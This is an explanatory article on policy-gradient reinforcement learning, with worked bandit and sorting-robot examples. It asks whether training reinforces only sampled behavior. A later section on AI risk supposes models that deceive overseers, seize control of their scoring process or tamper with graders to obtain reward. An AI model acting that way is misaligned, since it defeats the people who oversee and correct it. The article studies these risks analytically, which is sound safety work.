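# Why policy-gradient reinforcement learning only reinforces behaviors the policy actually samples

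## How policy-gradient training works and three claims about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Policy-gradient methods, one family of reinforcement learning algorithms, let the program act, score its behavior, and adjust its internal parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. Researchers have used them to train simulated robots and Atari players, and AI developers now use them to make large language models better at mathematics, programming and working as agents.

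A policy-gradient algorithm learns only from what the program actually did. Some AI safety researchers infer from this that the program never learns a strategy it never tries, and that reward shapes a trained system without becoming something the system wants. Critics answer that neural networks generalize far beyond the cases rewarded in training, and that a trained network may itself learn to search or plan. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of treating several claims as one. Separating those claims requires some knowledge of how the algorithm works.

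### A robot that sorts rubbish

Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to sort rubbish. Items pass along a belt, a camera photographs each one, and the arm drops it into one of four bins: paper, glass, metal or general waste. A neural network controls the arm. For each photograph, the network outputs four probabilities, say 50 percent for paper, 30 for glass, 15 for metal and 5 for general waste, and a program picks a bin at random using those probabilities. A policy is a rule like this one, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The network's weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it, determine the policy.

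A trajectory is one complete run of the policy at its task. Here a run is a batch of ten items, so a trajectory consists of ten photographs and ten choices. At the end, a supervisor counts the correctly sorted items, and that count is the reward. The robot receives only this count, with no information about which items it got wrong or which bins were right.

Whether a score of 5 is good depends on how the robot usually does. If it averages 6, the engineer can use 6 as the baseline and subtract it from each run's score to get that run's advantage. A run that scores 8 has an advantage of +2, and a run that scores 5 has an advantage of −1. Training then makes all ten choices in the better run a little more likely and all ten in the worse run a little less likely.

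The ten choices include the two mistakes in the run that scored 8, and a single run gives no way to tell them from the eight good choices. Over many runs, however, dropping a jam jar into the paper bin appears more often in low-scoring batches than in high-scoring ones, so the updates make it less likely overall, though learning this way is slow.

### The REINFORCE update

The classical version of the procedure is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined for networks with random outputs. Averaged over a batch of sampled trajectories, the change in the weights is

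$$\Delta\theta = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i), \qquad A_i = R_i - b$$

θ stands for all the network's weights, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. N is the number of trajectories in the batch, τᵢ is one of those trajectories, Rᵢ is its reward, b is the baseline and Aᵢ is the advantage. The policy with weights θ makes the choices in τᵢ with probability π_θ(τᵢ), and the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the ten choices. The gradient ∇_θ of a quantity gives the direction to move the weights to increase that quantity fastest. Each sampled trajectory contributes a step in the direction that makes it more likely if its advantage is positive, or in the opposite direction if its advantage is negative, and the step is proportional to the size of the advantage.

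The logarithm is there for a reason. Take a fixed batch of ten items and write the robot's expected reward as a sum over everything it could do, each trajectory's reward weighted by its probability. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{\tau} \pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau) \;=\; \sum_{\tau} \pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

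With four bins and ten items, the sum has 4¹⁰ terms, a little over a million, which is too many to run in practice. But the right-hand side is an average over what the policy does, so we can estimate it by sampling. Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update points in a direction that increases expected reward.

Subtracting a baseline does not change this result, provided the baseline does not depend on the sampled choices. The probabilities of all trajectories sum to one whatever the weights are, so the average of ∇ log π is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline leaves it zero. The baseline does change the noise. Without it, a run with 3 correct items out of 10 would still push up the probability of all its choices, only less strongly than a run with 8. Williams had no theory for choosing among baselines but found in simulations that an adaptive one could greatly speed up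 learning. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the later result that, under suitable conditions, the noise is smallest when the baseline equals the policy's expected reward in that situation.

The sampled gradient equals the exact gradient only on average. The exact gradient includes a trajectory with a probability of one in a million, weighted by that probability. In a training run that draws 100,000 trajectories, if the probability stays about the same throughout, that trajectory has roughly a 10 percent chance of being sampled at all. When it is sampled, it has the same weight as any other trajectory in its batch. This is far more than its weight in the exact gradient, which makes up for its absence from other runs in the average. In the roughly nine runs out of ten where it is never sampled, the reward it would have earned has no effect on training.

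The policy generates the trajectories it is trained on. Williams assumed that all exploration would come from randomness in the learner's output, though he noted that other strategies, such as systematic search, sometimes exist. After each update, the algorithm discards the old batch and draws a new one from the changed policy, which is called on-policy sampling.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, includes a small test of how much it matters which version of a model produces its training answers. One model was trained on correct answers from its starting version, and another was trained on correct answers from its current version. They did about equally well early in training. Later, when the current version had moved away from the starting one, the model trained on its own current answers had a clear advantage.

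### PPO and GRPO

Two refinements of REINFORCE account for much of current practice. One of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far the policy moves on one batch of data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) so that they could reuse each batch for several updates, which often caused destructively large changes with the plain method. Their algorithm compares the new probability of each sampled action with its old one. Once a well-rewarded action has become, say, 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further brings no more gain on that batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82 and the version without any limit averaged −0.39. Small increases still compound, so an action whose probability rises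 by a fifth every round goes from 1 percent to about 95 percent in 25 rounds.

PPO usually gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow. For a language model, the critic is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a critic. The model writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in the original experiments, and the group's mean score serves as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its score minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The original version also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

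The terms used for the sorting robot also apply to language models. The prompt is the situation, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and one full response or agent session is a trajectory. The starting model, which is the policy before reinforcement learning begins, is usually a language model already trained to predict a vast amount of text. Gong and colleagues describe GRPO as widely adopted for reasoning models and agents, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the "workhorse" of this stage of training.

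GRPO also shows the dependence on sampled behavior. If all 64 answers to a question are wrong, each one's score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward information to the update. The same happens if all 64 are right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) calculates that, with right-or-wrong rewards and a small chance p of a correct answer, a group of G answers is informative with a probability of about G × p. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will therefore get reward information from about 6 percent of its groups of 64.

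### Three claims

People who say that reinforcement learning "only reinforces what the policy does" may have any of three things in mind.

The update claim: each update carries reward information only about sampled behavior, that is, behavior the policy actually produced in some trajectory during training.

The reach claim: a policy will not learn a strategy that it never samples in training.

The goal claim: a policy trained this way does not come to pursue reward itself.

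The update claim follows from the formula. If the engineer changes the reward for a sequence of choices that the sorting robot never makes, training with the same random draws ends with exactly the same weights. The probabilities of untried choices can still change, because the probabilities must sum to one. If the glass bin becomes more likely for some photograph, at least one other bin becomes less likely. But the size of that change doesn't depend on the reward the untried choice would have earned.

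The formula doesn't specify how a weight change that makes one behavior more likely will affect other behaviors, and it has no term for the network's representations or goals. The reach claim and the goal claim are predictions about trained networks, and each needs premises beyond the formula.

### What the further claims take for granted

One assumption behind the reach claim is that training does not generalize to untried behavior. This is reasonable for a policy stored as a table, with a separate row of numbers for each situation, but a neural network uses the same weights in many situations. If the robot earns reward for putting brown bottles into the glass bin, the update alters weights that also process photographs of green bottles, and the robot may start to sort green bottles correctly without ever having done so in training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera,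 Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in small language models trained on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points, because switching had worked on other obstacles. Whether this counts as learning an unsampled strategy depends on how finely one divides strategies, since the model had often sampled switching tools after a failure but had never used this tool on this obstacle.

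Another premise is that the policy does not gradually come to sample new kinds of behavior. Suppose the supervisor also rewards speed. At first the arm carries each item to its bin, with a little random variation in where it lets go. Slightly early releases save time and score better, so the usual release point moves back, and random variation around the new point includes releases that are earlier still. Eventually the robot throws bottles across the room, which the starting policy would not have done in a million attempts. This is consistent with the literal reach claim, since the robot sampled throwing before it became the usual behavior. But it means that one cannot inspect the starting model and list what training cannot produce, which is the prediction people usually want from the claim.

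The evidence on drift in language models is mixed. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent without increasing the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts succeeded, which suggests that the model gained little ability to solve new problems. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used GRPO to train a small model that rewrites strings of symbols. Training first strengthened single rewriting steps and later combined several of them into valid shortcuts. The trained model reliably found solutions within 16 attempts, even in classes of problems where the starting model had found none in 1,024.

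The opposite danger also exists, and it gives the reach claim some support. Williams pointed out that one simple form of REINFORCE with two actions always settles on a single action, which has some chance of being the worse one even though the average update always favors the better one. An unlucky run of early samples can make the better action so rare that the policy stops trying it.

The reach claim also assumes that the network does not learn to search. If training rewards a network for comparing several possible moves in its internal computation before it acts, this method is itself sampled behavior and is reinforced. In an unfamiliar situation, the method can then produce a plan that appeared in no training run, and such plans are hard to predict from the training record.

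The goal claim assumes that the model has no concept of reward on which it could act. This is plausible for the sorting robot at the start of training. Its network has received only photographs of rubbish as input, so it makes no choices because of the supervisor's count, and the update has no such choices to strengthen. A pretrained language model, however, has been trained on a great deal of text about examinations, graders and reinforcement learning itself. If some of its sampled responses include reasoning about what the grader will accept, and those responses score above average, the update strengthens that reasoning as it would any other. In that case, the update claim counts against the goal claim. Even if the starting model lacks the concept of reward, the goal claim also requires that the concept not form during training.

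The reverse inference is equally mistaken. The theorem shows that training moves the weights in a direction that increases expected reward, but it doesn't show whether the resulting network represents the count. The robot may put bottles into the glass bin because they look like bottles, with nothing in the network that corresponds to the count.

### Why the claims matter for AI risk

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns extreme strategies, such as deceiving the people who oversee a system or seizing control of the process that scores it. Ordinary models rarely or never do such things in ordinary training runs. If the reach claim holds and drift is slow enough to notice, training is unlikely to find strategies so far from ordinary behavior, and developers can guard against them by watching what the policy does during training and stepping in when it begins to sample something dangerous.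 If training generalizes widely or produces networks that search, the absence of dangerous behavior during training is weaker evidence of safety, because such behavior could first appear afterward, in a situation that did not come up in training.

The goal claim affects what we should expect a capable system to do if it could tamper with its grader. A system that pursues reward itself has a reason to tamper whenever it can get away with it, even if its training tasks were harmless, whereas a system that pursues clean sorting has no such direct reason, though it may have learned a bad idea of what clean sorting is. The two claims are also independent. A robot might invent ways of sorting that it never tried in training and still care only about rubbish. A language model might seek reward without ever going beyond what its starting version sampled, if that version already reasoned about graders.

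## One update on a three-armed bandit worked by hand

A bandit is the smallest reinforcement learning problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." The policy faces the same situation every time, pulls one of several arms and receives that arm's reward. Each trajectory is a single action, so only that action can have earned the reward, and a reader can work out every effect of an update with a pocket calculator.

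A bandit has three arms that pay 0.5, 0 and 1. The policy currently draws arm 1 with probability 0.90, arm 2 with probability 0.09 and arm 3, the best arm, with probability 0.01. Its average reward is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.46, which serves as the baseline.

### The softmax update

The policy stores one adjustable number for each arm, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

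$$P_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Language models choose their next token in the same way, with a logit for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. REINFORCE needs the gradient of the log-probability of the arm that the policy drew, arm c. That log-probability is z_c minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Its derivative with respect to z_j is therefore 1 − P_j if j is the drawn arm and −P_j if it is not. Multiplying by the learning rate η and the advantage A gives the update, which Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyzes in detail:

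$$\Delta z_j = \eta\, A\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[j=c] - P_j\bigr)$$

The three changes always add up to zero. With a learning rate of 1, the bandit has three possible next steps.

| Arm drawn | Chance | Advantage | Changes to logits 1, 2, 3 | New probabilities of arms 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | +0.04 | +0.0040, −0.0036, −0.0004 | 90.07%, 8.94%, 0.996% |
| 2 | 9% | −0.46 | +0.4140, −0.4186, +0.0046 | 95.16%, 4.14%, 0.702% |
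| 3 | 1% | +0.54 | −0.4860, −0.0486, +0.5346 | 84.34%, 13.06%, 2.600% |

When the policy draws arm 2 and gets no reward, the update raises the logit of arm 3, which was not drawn, by 0.0046. Arm 3's probability still falls, from 1 percent to about 0.70 percent, because arm 1's logit rises ninety times as much. The two increases differ because the update raises the logits of the undrawn arms in proportion to their current probabilities. Arm 1's term in the softmax grows by half and arm 3's by less than half a percent, so the total grows and arm 3's share of it shrinks.

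In the last row, drawing the best arm also makes the worst arm more likely, from 9 to 13 percent. Arm 1 loses so much probability that both other arms gain.

Arm 3's payoff plays no part in the second row, which, with the baseline held at 0.46, would be the same if that arm paid nothing or paid a thousand. (The exact average does include a small contribution from arm 3's reward. A real algorithm doesn't know the exact average and has to estimate it from rewards it has received.)

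### Where the gradient on the rare arm comes from

Averaging the update over the three possible draws, weighted by probability, gives the exact gradient. The gradient for each logit is the arm's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which for arm 3 is 0.01 × 0.54 = 0.0054. The table shows where that number comes from. Draws of arm 1 contribute 0.90 × −0.0004 = −0.00036, draws of arm 2 contribute 0.09 × 0.0046 = +0.000414, and draws of arm 3 contribute 0.01 × 0.5346 = +0.005346. So 99 percent of the gradient on arm 3 comes from the one draw in a hundred that picks it, and its logit hardly moves on the other 99.

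Arm 3 is rarely drawn, but by Li's formula for the total size of the update, drawing it moves the logits about ten times as far as drawing arm 1 with the same advantage.

Arm 3's probability would fall even if the policy followed the exact gradient, with no sampling. One step would change the logits by +0.036, −0.0414 and +0.0054, and arm 3's probability would drop to 0.977 percent. Expected reward would still rise, because for now the quickest gain comes from moving probability from arm 2 to arm 1.

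Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show how long such a detour can last in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The arms in their example have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 94 percent of its probability on the worst arm. If the best arm starts at 5 percent and the second-best at 1 percent, exact gradient steps bring the policy close to the optimum within 100 iterations. If those two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves toward the second-best arm and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

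### The chance of never drawing an arm

If an arm's probability stays fixed at p, the chance of never sampling it in N draws is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small.

| Probability of the arm | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

It takes about 3/p draws to have a 95 percent chance of drawing an arm with probability p at least once, which is 300 draws if p is 1 percent and 3 million if p is one in a million.

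But training doesn't hold p fixed. In the worked example, a single unlucky draw of arm 2 raises the chance of missing arm 3 in the next hundred draws from 37 to 49 percent, assuming arm 3's probability then stays fixed. Each miss can make the next more likely. Whether the policy can miss the arm forever depends on how fast p falls. If pₜ is the arm's probability at draw t, the chance of missing it on every draw is the product of all the factors (1 − pₜ), which is above zero only if the probabilities pₜ have a finite sum. An arm whose probability halves at every miss may never come up again. If its probability falls only as 1/t, the sum grows without limit and the policy eventually draws the arm.

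### Updates that commit too fast

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls an update committal when it makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it just did, good or bad. The paper proves that such updates can make natural policy gradient settle permanently on a worse arm. Natural policy gradient rescales each step to account for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. For a softmax policy, this amounts to dividing the drawn arm's advantage by its probability. The plain update's steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain, and the division removes this damping.

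Their simplest case has two arms that pay 1 and 0, with a fixed baseline below zero. If the baseline is −1, the worse arm has an advantage of +1, so drawing it makes it more likely. Suppose the better arm starts at 27 percent and the step size is 1. As long as the policy keeps drawing the worse arm, that arm's probability rises from 73 percent to 91, 97, 99 and so on. The product of all these probabilities is about 64 percent, so in nearly two runs out of three the policy never tries the better arm. With the plain update and the same start, the better arm's probability falls only about as fast as 1/t, and the chance of missing it a thousand times in a row is below half a percent.

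In Chung and colleagues' simulations of this bandit, with 100 runs of 200 steps, natural policy gradient settled on the worse arm in 5, 14 or 22 percent of runs, depending on the step size, and did so most often with the largest step size.

The problem doesn't depend on the unusual baseline of −1. In the same paper's bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, natural policy gradient could converge to always choosing the second arm, even with the baseline that gives the least noisy gradient. That baseline can be below 0.7, and then drawing the second arm reinforces it. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this, though the gradient may be noisier.

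Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned the idea into a measurement. Imagine that an algorithm draws the same arm a at every step, and watch how fast the leftover probability, 1 − P(a), goes to zero. The committal rate is the largest exponent α for which the leftover shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵅ:

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Bigl\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\alpha}\,\bigl[1-\pi_t(a)\bigr] < \infty \Bigr\}$$

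A method that is certain to reach the best arm must have a committal rate of at most 1 on every worse arm. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. Natural policy gradient and a variant that rescales every gradient to the same length both have infinite rates, and both have a positive probability of ending on any arm. The theorem assumes that the policy generates its own samples, that all rewards are positive and free of noise, and that the algorithm subtracts no baseline. Drawing a fixed-size batch at each step instead of a single arm doesn't help.

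When the exact gradient is known, the error of the flawed methods shrinks exponentially, while that of plain policy gradient shrinks only as 1/t. Mei, Dai and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which arm is best, no algorithm can both be certain to reach the best arm and converge faster than 1/t. The simple form of REINFORCE that Williams warned about has the same fault, because each rewarded draw closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the drawn arm's probability and 1.

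One repair is to run the method several times and keep the best result. If a single run fails 22 percent of the time, five independent runs all fail about once in 2,000 tries. Another is to draw arms from a separate distribution that keeps sampling all of them, and to reweight the rewards to correct for the difference. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient then converges to the best arm, provided the smallest sampling probability falls more slowly than 1/√t. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, also keeps rare arms in play, but it stops the policy from settling fully on the best one.

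The simplest fix is the baseline used in the worked example. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves that subtracting the policy's true average reward makes natural policy gradient converge to the best arm with probability 1, provided the learning rate is suitably controlled when rewards are noisy. With the baseline, below-average arms lose probability when the policy draws them. The noise in the gradient remains unbounded, so the benefit must come from less aggressive updates.

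This makes it hard to apply the negative results to current practice. Mei and colleagues suggest in the 2021 paper that these results explain why PPO, which many researchers interpret as a form of natural policy gradient, performs so differently with different random seeds. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover PPO's critic or its limit on step size.

### What plain policy gradient guarantees

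*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proves that plain softmax policy gradient converges to the best arm of a bandit with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, however large, provided no two arms have the same average reward. This holds even with noisy rewards and without a baseline or an exploration bonus.

The core of the proof starts by assuming that from some point on the policy draws only one arm. Then the probabilities of all the other arms, summed over all future draws, must be finite, or else one of them would come up again. Each draw moves the chosen arm's logit by at most a constant times the other arms' total probability at that draw, so the logit's total movement is finite too. But if every logit stays finite, every arm's probability stays above some fixed positive value, and the policy would keep drawing all of them, which contradicts the assumption. A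 longer argument along the same lines rules out a policy that keeps switching among worse arms and abandons the best.

This seems to contradict the reach claim that good strategies are lost for ever. In a bandit with plain updates and unlimited time, nothing is lost for ever, but recovery can take a long time. For exact gradients, Mei, Xiao and colleagues bounded the shortfall in reward after t steps by 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best arm ever has. If c is one in a thousand, the bound is a million divided by t.

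*Small steps no more* includes a simulation with four arms whose average rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the optimum after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. Runs got stuck when a few early draws pushed the probability P of a worse arm close to 1. The factor 1 − P was then close to 0, so each further draw of that arm barely changed the policy.

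Small learning rates are safer, but they may have to be very small. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a bandit with two good arms that differ by a small gap Δ and many bad ones. As the policy abandons the bad arms, both good arms gain probability, but by chance they gain unequally. Unless the learning rate is around Δ² or below (0.0001 for a gap of 0.01), one of the two good arms, determined at random, has nearly all the probability by the time the bad arms are gone. If that is the worse arm, the policy can keep losing Δ per draw for the whole period analyzed. The proof concerns a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm, though Lattimore's simulations of the ordinary version behave the same way.

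*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves that, for ordinary discrete updates with a small enough learning rate, the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of draws. With ten arms, a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1 and a million draws, the result holds for learning rates up to about 0.000005.

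Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, allow much larger learning rates in the continuous-time model, but their bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. If one of ten arms trails the best by 0.1 and the rest trail it by 1, with unit noise and half the permitted learning rate, the bound on lost reward exceeds 300 trillion, so it is uninformative for runs of fewer than 300 trillion steps. Actual performance may be far better than these bounds, but we can't use the guarantee of eventual success to predict what a training run of realistic length will find.

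All of this applies to a single situation in which each arm has its own logit. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee for any learning rate to arms that share parameters, provided the shared features meet certain conditions. A language model is very different from both cases.

### The same squeeze in language models

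At each step of a response, a language model faces something like a bandit with very many arms. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training lowers the probability of rare tokens, just as drawing arm 2 lowered the probability of arm 3. When a wrong answer contains a token other than the most likely one, the probability that token loses goes mostly to the most likely token. When an answer is right, the most likely token is also the one most likely to appear in it, so it gets the most reinforcement.

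The second half of this argument is incomplete, since a favorite that often leads to wrong answers also gets the most penalties, so the measurements are more persuasive than the derivation. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tracked the average log-probability of the tokens at each rank. Under GRPO, the gap between the first-ranked token and the others widened during training, and the models increasingly wrote their first-ranked tokens. Training only on correct answers strengthened the effect. Training only on incorrect answers slowed it but did not stop it. The pattern fits the bandit arithmetic, but a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so updates from other situations may account for some of it.

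In a small example from the same paper, a policy makes three choices in a row, each from four actions, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. After GRPO training, the policy produced only one of the six. Adding an entropy bonus recovered all six but also spread probability over useless actions, and only 48 percent of the resulting sequences earned a reward.

Peng and colleagues propose a more selective remedy. When an answer is correct, their method gives part of the credit for each token to the other high-ranked candidates at that point. When an answer is wrong, it penalizes a token more heavily if it was the model's first choice. In the small example, this kept all six sequences with 100 percent accuracy. On mathematics, logic and programming tests, it did better than GRPO whether the model had one attempt at a problem or many. The method raises the probability of tokens the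 model didn't write, but it picks them because they were already likely and doesn't measure what reward they would have earned.

*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) changes the weight of each update according to how surprising the action was. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the action's probability, so it is large for rare actions. The method multiplies advantage by surprisal and passes the product through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It then scales the ordinary update by the result. Rare successes keep nearly their full weight, rare failures lose most of theirs, and routine actions keep about half.

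In the worked bandit, the weights are 0.50 for arm 1, 0.25 for arm 2 and 0.92 for arm 3. With these weights, drawing arm 2 lowers arm 3's probability from 1 percent to 0.92 percent, compared with 0.70 percent under the plain update. Averaged over all three possible draws at this learning rate, the plain update lowers arm 3's probability to 0.986 percent, while the weighted update raises it to 1.005 percent.

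Osband tested the method on a version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the network guesses a digit and learns only whether it was right. The weighting closed about half the gap between ordinary policy gradient and training on the correct labels. The advantage persisted with 100 guesses per image, when little sampling noise remained, so the weighting must improve the average direction of the update as well as its reliability. It also beat REINFORCE and PPO at training small transformers to reverse token sequences, and its lead grew as the task got harder. But the weight multiplies the update from an action the policy has taken, so if the policy never draws arm 3, there is no update from that arm to multiply.

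## Which learning algorithms the claims cover

Some reinforcement learning algorithms can learn to favor an action that never appears in their training data. They train a network to predict the reward of any action, then choose actions based on those predictions, even the untried ones. Whether the three claims hold therefore depends on the algorithm, as one small problem shows.

Suppose the engineer lets the sorting robot choose the speed of its belt, a number a between 0 and 1. A faster belt gets more rubbish sorted, with diminishing returns, but above 0.7 the belt jams and the robot sorts nothing:

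$$r(a) = \begin{cases} 1-(1-a)^2 & \text{if } a \le 0.7 \\ 0 & \text{if } a > 0.7 \end{cases}$$

The best speed is 0.7, which gives a reward of 0.91. So far the robot has only run the belt at speeds below 0.5, where the reward stays under 0.75, so its data contain no sign of the jam.

### Two gradients that agree until the data run out

REINFORCE needs a policy that acts at random, so the robot draws its speed a from a normal distribution with mean m = 0.3 and standard deviation 0.05. Its average reward is then 0.5075. The gradient of a draw's log-probability with respect to m is (a − m)/0.05². A draw of 0.35 has an advantage of +0.07 and raises the mean by 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 times the learning rate. A draw of 0.25 has an advantage of −0.07 and raises the mean by the same amount, because raising the mean makes slower speeds less likely.

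As the mean rises, the robot begins to draw speeds above 0.5 and eventually a few above 0.7. If the spread stays at 0.05, the mean settles near 0.6, where about 2 percent of draws still jam the belt. Each jam lowers the mean sharply, and together the jams cancel the small increases from the other draws. The policy has moved well beyond its early data, but it drew and scored the faster speeds on the way.

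Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, works differently. One network, the actor, outputs a single action for each situation. A critic, Q, predicts how much reward will follow from any action in that situation. The actor's weights θ then move in the direction that raises the critic's prediction:

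$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)$$

Here s is the situation and μ_θ(s) is the actor's choice. The first gradient is the slope of the critic, or how steeply the predicted reward would rise if the belt ran slightly faster. The reward the robot received doesn't appear in this formula and affects the actor only through the critic's training.

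Suppose the critic has learned the curve 1 − (1 − a)², which fits all the data perfectly, and extends it to untried speeds. At a speed of 0.3, the curve's slope is 1.4, the same as the average push under REINFORCE. The slope is still 0.6 at a speed of 0.7 and stays positive until 1. Starting from 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no new data, the actor passes 0.7 on its fourth update and 0.99 on its twentieth. The critic predicts a reward of almost 1 at that speed, but the actual reward is 0.

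A different critic's predictions might have leveled off after 0.5, and the actor would have stopped there. The data fit both critics, so the network's structure and starting weights determine which one training produces. When Lillicrap and colleagues compared their critics' predictions with actual returns, the predictions were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, though DDPG still learned good policies. DDPG normally keeps collecting data, with random noise added to the actor's choices. The robot would soon run the belt at 0.75 and get no reward, and DDPG would train the critic on that result.

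Researchers call both of these policy-gradient methods, and each has a theorem behind it, so we can't tell from the label whether the claims apply. The update claim still holds for DDPG in a narrow sense, because changing the true reward for a speed of 0.9 wouldn't change the final weights if the training data stayed the same. But DDPG can also push the policy toward an untried action based on a prediction of its value. If the robot keeps acting, the literal reach claim may also hold, because the robot soon tries the speed it has come to favor. It favored that speed before trying it, however, so its past behavior is a poor guide to what it will do next.

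### What PPO's critic does

PPO's critic usually predicts reward from the situation alone and doesn't rate individual actions. Its errors can therefore make a sampled action look better or worse than it was, but they can't produce a ranking of unsampled actions.

One intermediate design, the "all-actions" policy gradient, uses a critic that rates every action and updates all of them at once, including those not sampled. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues point out in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) that each action's update is still multiplied by its current probability, as in the bandit's exact gradient, so a rare action's probability rises slowly even if the critic rates it highly. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40 percent of rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner sees the reward every action would have earned. After they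 added a third action that always loses, the policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a method without the probability factor stayed constant.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, go further and move the policy straight toward the action the critic ranks highest. In a problem with two actions, undoing 1,000 ordinary policy-gradient updates takes at least 1,000 updates in the opposite direction. With their method and a learning rate of 1, it takes at most nine. But their method depends more on the critic. On the belt problem, it would push the robot toward a speed of 1 from the first update.

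### Best-of-n selection and rejection fine-tuning

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a separate scorer picks the best one. In the bandit worked by hand earlier, the best arm had a probability of 1 percent. Picking the best of 64 draws yields that arm 47 percent of the time, without changing the policy's weights. If the arm's probability were one in a million, it would yield that arm 0.006 percent of the time.

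Rejection fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate the selected answers, all of which the model wrote itself. If it imitated them perfectly, one round would raise the probability of choosing the best arm from 1 to 47 percent. On the belt problem, one round would move the mean from 0.3 to about 0.42, the average for the fastest of 64 draws. When every correct answer is kept and the rest are discarded, the update is the same as REINFORCE with a weight of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

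A model combined with a best-of-n selector searches for high reward, because the selector compares answers by their scores. That search happens outside the model, which may not represent the score at all.

### Sampled, but by whom?

Suppose a human operator once ran the belt at 0.65 and got a reward of 0.88. The robot's mean is 0.3, seven standard deviations away, so it would practically never sample that speed itself. But if it trains to imitate the operator, its mean moves toward 0.65. The reach claim is about what the policy itself samples, so it doesn't hold for training on someone else's demonstrations.

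Reusing such data in a policy gradient is harder. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) write in *Soft Actor-Critic* that conventional policy gradients can't directly reuse past experience. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the learner's probability of taking the action to the probability under the policy that collected the data. If the operator's speeds follow a bell curve around 0.65 with the same width as the learner's, that ratio is about two in a hundred billion for a speed of 0.65. The corrected update estimates the learner's own gradient, so it gives almost no weight to an action the learner almost never takes.

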